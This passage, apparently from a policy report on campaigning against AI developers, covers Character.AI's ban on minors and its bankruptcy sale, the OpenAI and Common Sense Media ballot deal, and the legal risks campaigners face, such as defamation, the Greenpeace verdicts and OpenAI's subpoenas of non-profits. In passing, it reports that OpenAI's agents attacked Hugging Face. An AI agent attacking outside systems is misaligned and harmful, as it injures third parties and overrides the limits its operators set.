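The order of events doesn't settle much about why Character.AI acted, and the company cited both news reports and questions from regulators. Comparing companies is more useful. The FTC sent orders to seven companies, but only Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors that autumn, so the inquiry can't have been enough on its own. Character.AI differed from the others in that several families had already sued it and companionship was most of its business rather than a feature of a larger product. It would have had trouble surviving a reputation for endangering children.

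The ban also affected only about a tenth of Character.AI's registered users, and the company was giving up its conversations with them to protect its business with the rest. According to the states' court filing, reported by Giella, the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors.

The lawsuits led to much of what officials did and to many of the new laws, so the three should not be treated as separate causes. The states' investigation of Character.AI began after Garcia's suit, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*. The lawsuits also prompted California politicians to pass chatbot bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Garcia's decision to sue therefore deserves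 some credit for what officials did a year later.

ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative have a weaker claim to credit for the ban. Their report came out less than two months before the company's announcement, and the ban was close to what they had asked for. But the senators wanted nearly the same ban, and the company had been under legal pressure for almost a year before the groups published anything.

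### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Campaigners could easily read the bankruptcy as proof that they had destroyed the company, and other developers as a warning against agreeing to anything.

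Neither reading fits the finances well. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Suppose minors had brought in a tenth of its revenue, in line with their share of US accounts. The ban would then explain the whole loss only if monthly revenue had been at least $80 million beforehand. That isn't plausible for a business that sold for about $52 million in total, including Disney's $20 million for a technology licence. Legal bills and settlements must have hurt its finances, but the company hasn't said how much they cost.

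The bankruptcy also put the company's promises in doubt, because the app was going to change owners. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of users' private chats, in which many users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They said the proposed terms wouldn't require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. At their urging, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect users' privacy.

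On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by an investment firm, had won the auction for the app. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

This is a clear concession on children's data, and it resulted more from the attorneys general's objections than from campaigners' pressure. It seems to have cost the sellers little. Smirks and Pangs originally offered $10 million for the platform and its user data, and its final bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The auction probably drove up the price, but losing the children's accounts didn't deter the buyer.

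The exclusion depends on registered ages, so it may miss children who claimed to be adults. The new owner will receive adults' chats and decide whether to keep teenagers out. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but that commitment is new, and the buyer has no record of keeping such promises.

### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

In 2025 Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, to restrict companion chatbots for children. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, fearing it might unintentionally keep minors from using such tools at all. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* blamed the industry for the defeat and promised that the group would come back stronger.

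Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, which would let California's voters pass a law that the governor couldn't veto. OpenAI responded with its own measure. CalMatters (2026) explains that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans on the AI systems children could use. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win.

A ballot measure is an unusually effective threat because it has a set date and public terms, and its sponsors can withdraw it if the other side offers enough. OpenAI fought back with a rival measure, which could have split the vote or confused people who wanted to protect children.

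On 9 January 2026 the two sides dropped both measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, it would require companies to:

- use technology to identify users who are children;
- stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romantic relationships with them;
- give parents control over their children's use of AI;
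- end advertising aimed at children.

Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* says that, under the initiative, independent auditors would examine chatbots for risks to minors and report to the attorney general. This arrangement is stronger than the one in the White House Accord of 2026, under which auditors report to the company's board.

In return, Common Sense Media gave up a ban on phones in schools and a clause letting parents and children sue major AI companies, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The same report says OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, or about 0.05 percent of its annualized revenue at the time, to get the joint measure on the ballot.

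LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other online safety groups criticised the joint measure for protecting children too little. The best argument on their side is probably that the measure gives families no new right to sue. Families' lawsuits had done more than anything else to make chatbot companies act, but Common Sense Media agreed to a law that would leave enforcement mostly to officials. Families could still bring ordinary product-liability cases, but those are slow and hard to win.

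The two partners replied that their measure would give young users of AI the strongest protection in the country, with no federal law in place. This is a reasonable answer if the alternative was another defeat. The industry had just helped block Common Sense Media's bill, and an expensive fight between two measures might have left California with neither. The partnership also moved OpenAI from opposing new rules to funding an effort to pass some.

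Agreeing to support a measure was still a very early stage of concession. OpenAI would have had nothing to comply with until the sponsors had collected hundreds of thousands of signatures to get it on the ballot and a majority of voters had approved it. Meanwhile, OpenAI got rid of the harsher measure at once and could describe a leading critic as its partner. A campaigner who makes this kind of deal would do better to keep the harsher proposal active until the company has done what it promised.

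### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Public sympathy is an obvious difference between the two causes. In Baron and Diermeier's model, if a campaign has a 50 percent chance of beating a company that fights back, tripling the public's sympathy raises the chance to 75 percent. Children attract sympathy from both political parties, which is why 42 attorneys general could agree about Character.AI's data.

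Identifiable victims also make it easier to sue. Garcia and the Raines could sue because their sons had died, while the non-profits that want to freeze AI development could cite only diverted resources as their injury. AI incidents can also have identifiable victims, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but people sympathize less with a software company than with a grieving parent.

Campaigners focused on risks such as biological weapons would also find the child-safety groups' testing hard to copy. Volunteers with ordinary accounts can check how a chatbot treats a 14-year-old, but checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes experts and preferably a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Testers also can't publish their most alarming transcripts, because those might help someone build such a weapon.

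The demands also differ in cost. Character.AI closed its chats to about a tenth of its registered users, and OpenAI added controls that most customers never see. Nobody in these cases asked a developer to postpone its next model, a delay that could cost billions of dollars. The concessions are therefore good evidence that developers will accept cheap safety measures when enough people are angry, but very weak evidence that they would accept expensive ones. Among demands about catastrophic risk, the closest in cost are publishing system cards promptly and giving access to outside testers.

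Campaigners on catastrophic risk may gain more from allying with parents and child-safety groups than from imitating them. When eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, they mainly accused it of falsely claiming that its products were safe, especially for children. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits also cited the company's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Parents who sued over chatbots and researchers who worry about losing control of AI can now use the same evidence that OpenAI's assurances were unreliable.

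Their interests could diverge in settlement talks. OpenAI could agree to better age checks and a large payment if the states dropped the claims about agents. The attorneys general would get a victory that voters understood, and OpenAI would avoid the more expensive changes.

The Habib family's demand would be harder to settle that way. The family wants children kept off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. Many campaigners want the same rule for every powerful model, so that developers have to prove a model is safe before people can use it. A court that granted the family's demand would have to decide who does the verifying and what counts as a pass, and AI safety researchers could use the answers.

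## Legal and reputational risks for campaigners

Parents, non-profits and attorneys general have sued AI developers, but companies can also use the courts against their critics, and they can do a lot of damage without winning. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Suppose a group with an income of $75,000 a year faces a lawsuit that would cost $300,000 to defend. It would spend four years' income on lawyers, and even with a 95 percent chance of winning, it would still risk owing damages. The same expense would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

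### What a company can sue over

Defamation is the most obvious risk for a group that publishes accusations. The accused company has to prove that the group published a false statement of fact that harmed its reputation. Opinions such as "this developer is reckless" are mostly safe, but a court can check a claim such as "this developer skipped its biological weapons tests."

A public figure also has to prove actual malice, a standard that the Supreme Court set for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended to public figures. It means that the speaker published a statement while knowing it was false or seriously doubting it, not that the speaker acted out of spite. A watchdog that honestly misreads a system card should therefore win, but it might lose if its own emails show that its staff didn't believe the accusation.

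OpenAI and Google would almost certainly count as public figures in a defamation case about AI safety. A little-known start-up might not, and in most states it would then have to prove only that the campaigners were careless. A mistake about a small company can therefore carry more legal risk than one about a large company.

A company can also sue for interference with its contracts if campaigners deliberately and improperly cause a customer to break one. Any campaign that works through customers tries to reduce the target's business, so liability depends largely on whether the campaigners use improper methods, which include lies and threats of violence. It's much safer to ask a university not to renew a contract than to use a false claim to persuade it to break one. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that civil rights activists who boycotted white merchants in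 Mississippi didn't owe damages for business lost through peaceful protest, only for losses caused by violence.

Racketeering claims are the most frightening because a winning plaintiff gets triple damages. Congress passed the racketeering law, RICO, in 1970 to fight organised crime. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendants conducted an "enterprise" through a pattern of crimes listed in the law, such as fraud or extortion.

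Baron and Diermeier compare campaigns to extortion in an economic sense, but the legal definition is narrower. In *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the Supreme Court held that anti-abortion protesters who disrupted clinics hadn't committed extortion, because they hadn't obtained any property from the clinics. Campaigners who offered to leave a company alone in return for a donation would face much greater legal risk.

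### Limits on charities

US groups that want their donors to get a tax deduction usually register as charities. The tax limits on charities' lobbying apply to legislation, so asking a company to change its safety policy doesn't count toward them. But campaigners often lobby lawmakers too. Most charities can choose a spending test that lets them spend up to 20 percent of their first $500,000 in annual spending on lobbying, and smaller percentages above that. A group that spends $400,000 a year could spend $80,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $20,000 on urging the public to contact legislators.

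Charities can't support or oppose candidates. QuitGPT's first demand, that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and the Republicans, would have been risky for a charity to make near an election. Blockades are risky too, because the Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1975 that a group urging protesters to break local laws didn't qualify for tax exemption.

### What anti-SLAPP laws do

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that a company brings mainly to silence or exhaust a critic. Many US states have anti-SLAPP laws that let the critic end such a case early. In California, the critic must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The company must then show that its claim has at least some merit. Most evidence-gathering stops while the court decides, and a critic who wins can recover legal fees from the company, which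 covers most of the cost of defending the suit.

Musk's social network X, which he later merged with xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, partly under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits over speech on public issues. Other states give critics less protection or none, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply these state laws.

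### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Greenpeace lost a lawsuit in North Dakota, which has no anti-SLAPP law, and the size of the loss could destroy the organization. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people camped near the route of the Dakota Access oil pipeline to support the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared for its water supply. The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, accused Greenpeace of paying professional protesters, training others and sending lockboxes for protesters to attach themselves to equipment. Greenpeace said there was no evidence for this and that it had little or no involvement, according to AP's *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026).

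In March 2025 a jury found three Greenpeace organisations liable and awarded Energy Transfer almost $667 million. The Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International* lists claims including defamation, trespass, nuisance, conspiracy, interference with business, and aiding and abetting. Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million that October. He found, among other things, that the pipeline's developers had no interest in the land and so couldn't claim for trespass on it, although the landowner could. He also struck out all the punitive damages for defamation.

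Gion entered the final judgment in February 2026, with 11 percent annual interest from the date of the verdict. The interest adds about $38 million a year, and Greenpeace USA's assets are far smaller than the judgment even without it.

Greenpeace asked for a new trial, partly because many people in the county had bad memories of the protests and depended on the energy industry for work. North Dakota Monitor's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that Gion refused on 2 November 2026 and noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial. He left the alleged legal errors to the appeal, which Greenpeace (2026) announced the same day. The state Supreme Court could still overturn the judgment.

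An appeal doesn't necessarily protect a group's finances while the case is pending, because a defendant usually has to post a bond to delay payment. Early in the trial, when Energy Transfer was seeking $900 million, Greenpeace told the state Supreme Court that a bond of that size "would effectively destroy" it.

Greenpeace International responded with a lawsuit in the Netherlands, the first under a new European anti-SLAPP directive. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that Gion must bar it from arguing there that the American case had no legal basis, according to National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026). Greenpeace International also can't seek Dutch compensation that would cancel out the verdict, but it can still sue over matters the jury didn't decide.

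Energy Transfer first sued Greenpeace in August 2017 under federal racketeering law. A judge dismissed the suit in 2019, holding that donating to a cause and publishing articles by like-minded people didn't make Greenpeace part of a racketeering enterprise. Energy Transfer sued in state court later the same month and won with ordinary claims, which don't require proof of an enterprise or a pattern of crimes.

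Resolute Forest Products, a Canadian timber company, sued Greenpeace in 2016 for racketeering and defamation over statements about its logging. After the case moved to California, a federal judge threw out the racketeering claims and ordered Resolute to pay about $800,000 of the defendants' legal fees. He ruled for Greenpeace on the remaining claims in 2023.

Energy Transfer denies that its suit against Greenpeace was a SLAPP, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace ordered to pay USD660 million to Energy Transfer*. Whatever the company's motive, the case should concern some AI campaigners more than others. A watchdog that only compares system cards with promises could still defame a company, but it wouldn't be trespassing or damaging equipment. Stop AI, which has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, faces more legal risk, as does any group that helps to train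 or equip people for a blockade.

### Subpoenas in someone else's lawsuit

A group can also be subpoenaed in a lawsuit in which nobody has accused it of anything. In a federal case, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. The group can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to hand over the documents unless a judge orders it to. Judges are supposed to protect people and groups outside the case from unreasonable burdens. The First Amendment also gives some protection to a group's internal communications and lists of supporters, a principle that goes back to the NAACP's refusal to give Alabama its membership list in the 1950s.

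Anti-SLAPP laws do little to help a group that receives a subpoena, because they let defendants get claims dismissed and the group isn't a defendant. The group also usually has to pay its own lawyer, even if the demand is unreasonable.

### What OpenAI demanded

On 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI, one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project, where he was the only employee. OpenAI wanted documents from them for its litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the company's restructuring.

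Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, found that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. The others were Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate misconduct. All had criticised the restructuring.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home during dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, a post on the blog thezvi, transcribes them.

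| What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
|---|---|
| Any role Musk had in founding or funding Encode | Yes |
| Contact or coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute (two requests) | Yes |
| Any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Documents on Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
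| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. In August 2025 a judge let it pursue claims that he had tried to harm the company through press statements and social media posts, among other means, according to Malay Mail (2025). Proof that he was secretly paying OpenAI's critics might have supported those claims.

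The unlimited requests are much harder to defend. SB 53, California's AI safety law, had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit, and legislators were still debating it when Calvin got his subpoena. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how even the question of Musk's funding was relevant, because the links were so speculative. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

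### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' answers

Kwon said subpoenas were a routine step in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the other groups, which had also opposed the restructuring. He also said requests for "all" documents were standard language that the two sides' lawyers would negotiate down. This practice may be normal between large companies, but an organisation with one employee has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate.

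Calvin replied that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to the group. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. He said he would happily have answered a simple question about Musk's money, and that OpenAI could have looked up The Midas Project's tax return, which showed income of less than $75,000. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

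Some of the strongest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

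The court also became uneasy about how much information OpenAI was requesting in the case. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". On 29 August, a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into the bid and any involvement by Meta, at least temporarily (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling didn't settle whether the critics had to answer their subpoenas, and the Future of Life Institute received one in October.

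OpenAI had beaten Musk at trial by late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). It apparently won without the documents that Encode and The Midas Project had withheld, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI needed them.

### What the subpoenas cost, and who benefited

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project suffered a longer-lasting harm. Johnston said that every insurer turned him down when he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is his own account, but it is plausible, because a group just subpoenaed by one of the world's richest companies is a bad risk for an insurer. OpenAI may not have intended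 this, but a company can make campaigning much riskier for a critic without suing it.

The subpoenas also brought the critics a lot of publicity. Calvin's account spread widely on X, and several former OpenAI employees publicly took his side. Coverage of Johnston's story continued after the restructuring was complete, with Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons non-profit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

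King's boycott research suggests that companies give in mainly to protect their reputations. If so, retaliating against campaigners can make resisting more damaging to a company. But the coverage was mostly about OpenAI's treatment of its critics. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people got a story about subpoenas instead of one about who would control the company's charitable assets.

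### How campaigners lose credibility

The best-known example of a wrong allegation also involves Greenpeace. In 1995 its activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic, and Shell abandoned the plan. Greenpeace then admitted that it had greatly overestimated how much oil was still on board and apologised to Shell. Its opponents could cite the mistake in later disputes.

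An AI watchdog could easily make a similar mistake because much of the evidence is private. A developer may have run a test without publishing it, or may read an unclear rule differently, as OpenAI did when The Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53. If a watchdog gets one accusation wrong, reporters will be slower to cover its next one. QuitGPT's totals, which counted social media shares along with cancellations, could cause the same distrust even if nobody meant to mislead.

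Funding from a competitor gives people a reason to discount an accusation, though it doesn't make the accusation false. Kwon pointed out that The Midas Project was formed around the time Musk sued OpenAI. The timing is roughly right, since Musk first sued in February 2024 and Johnston dates the group to about a month later, but it is very weak evidence that Musk and the group were connected. Johnston had also publicly said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

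OpenAI's rivals had an interest in helping its critics, so it wasn't absurd to suspect that some of these groups had their support. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Meta had urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

Campaign groups that keep their donors secret find it harder to answer suspicions that a developer's competitors fund them. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary, who said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" over their funding and wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they work in the industry, but a group that demands transparency from developers will look hypocritical if it won't say who pays for its work.

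Campaigners can also lose access to the company, which matters more if the access was useful. The San Francisco Foundation got a meeting with OpenAI, but Bell says the company's representatives didn't answer its questions about the restructuring. METR would lose much more, because it can't test unreleased models without the developers' permission. It therefore makes sense for testers and campaigners to be separate organisations, as long as the campaigners don't claim to speak for the testers.

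### Precautions

A campaign group can most easily protect itself against a defamation suit by describing what the documents show. "The framework promises a risk rating, and we couldn't find one in the system card" is much easier to defend than "the company broke the law". Asking the company for comment before publication catches some mistakes, and a record of the exchange helps show that the group didn't ignore doubts about its claim. If the group still gets something wrong, it should correct the error as prominently as it made the accusation.

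Groups that organise protests need clear rules against trespass and damage, and should have a lawyer check what they tell volunteers. Separate legal entities may limit the harm from a lawsuit, but in Greenpeace's case the jury held all three Greenpeace defendants liable.

Johnston looked for insurance after the subpoenas arrived, when it was too late. Before announcing its first campaign, a new group should buy insurance and find a lawyer who will answer subpoenas. It should also check whether the policy covers responding to a subpoena in someone else's case, because insurance against defamation claims may not.

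Campaigners should write emails assuming that the target's lawyers may read them. The OpenAI Files relied partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and handing over everything OpenAI wanted would have identified some of them. A group can reduce this risk by not recording names it doesn't need and by deleting old files on a regular schedule. But it has to stop deleting relevant files once it expects litigation, because courts punish people who destroy evidence.

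Finally, a group can publish a funding policy before anyone asks for one. The group could commit to refusing money from AI developers, their executives and their major investors, and to naming every large donor who agrees to be named. Such a policy wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from sending subpoenas, but it would have made Kwon's questions about funding easier to answer and the demands for other information harder to justify.
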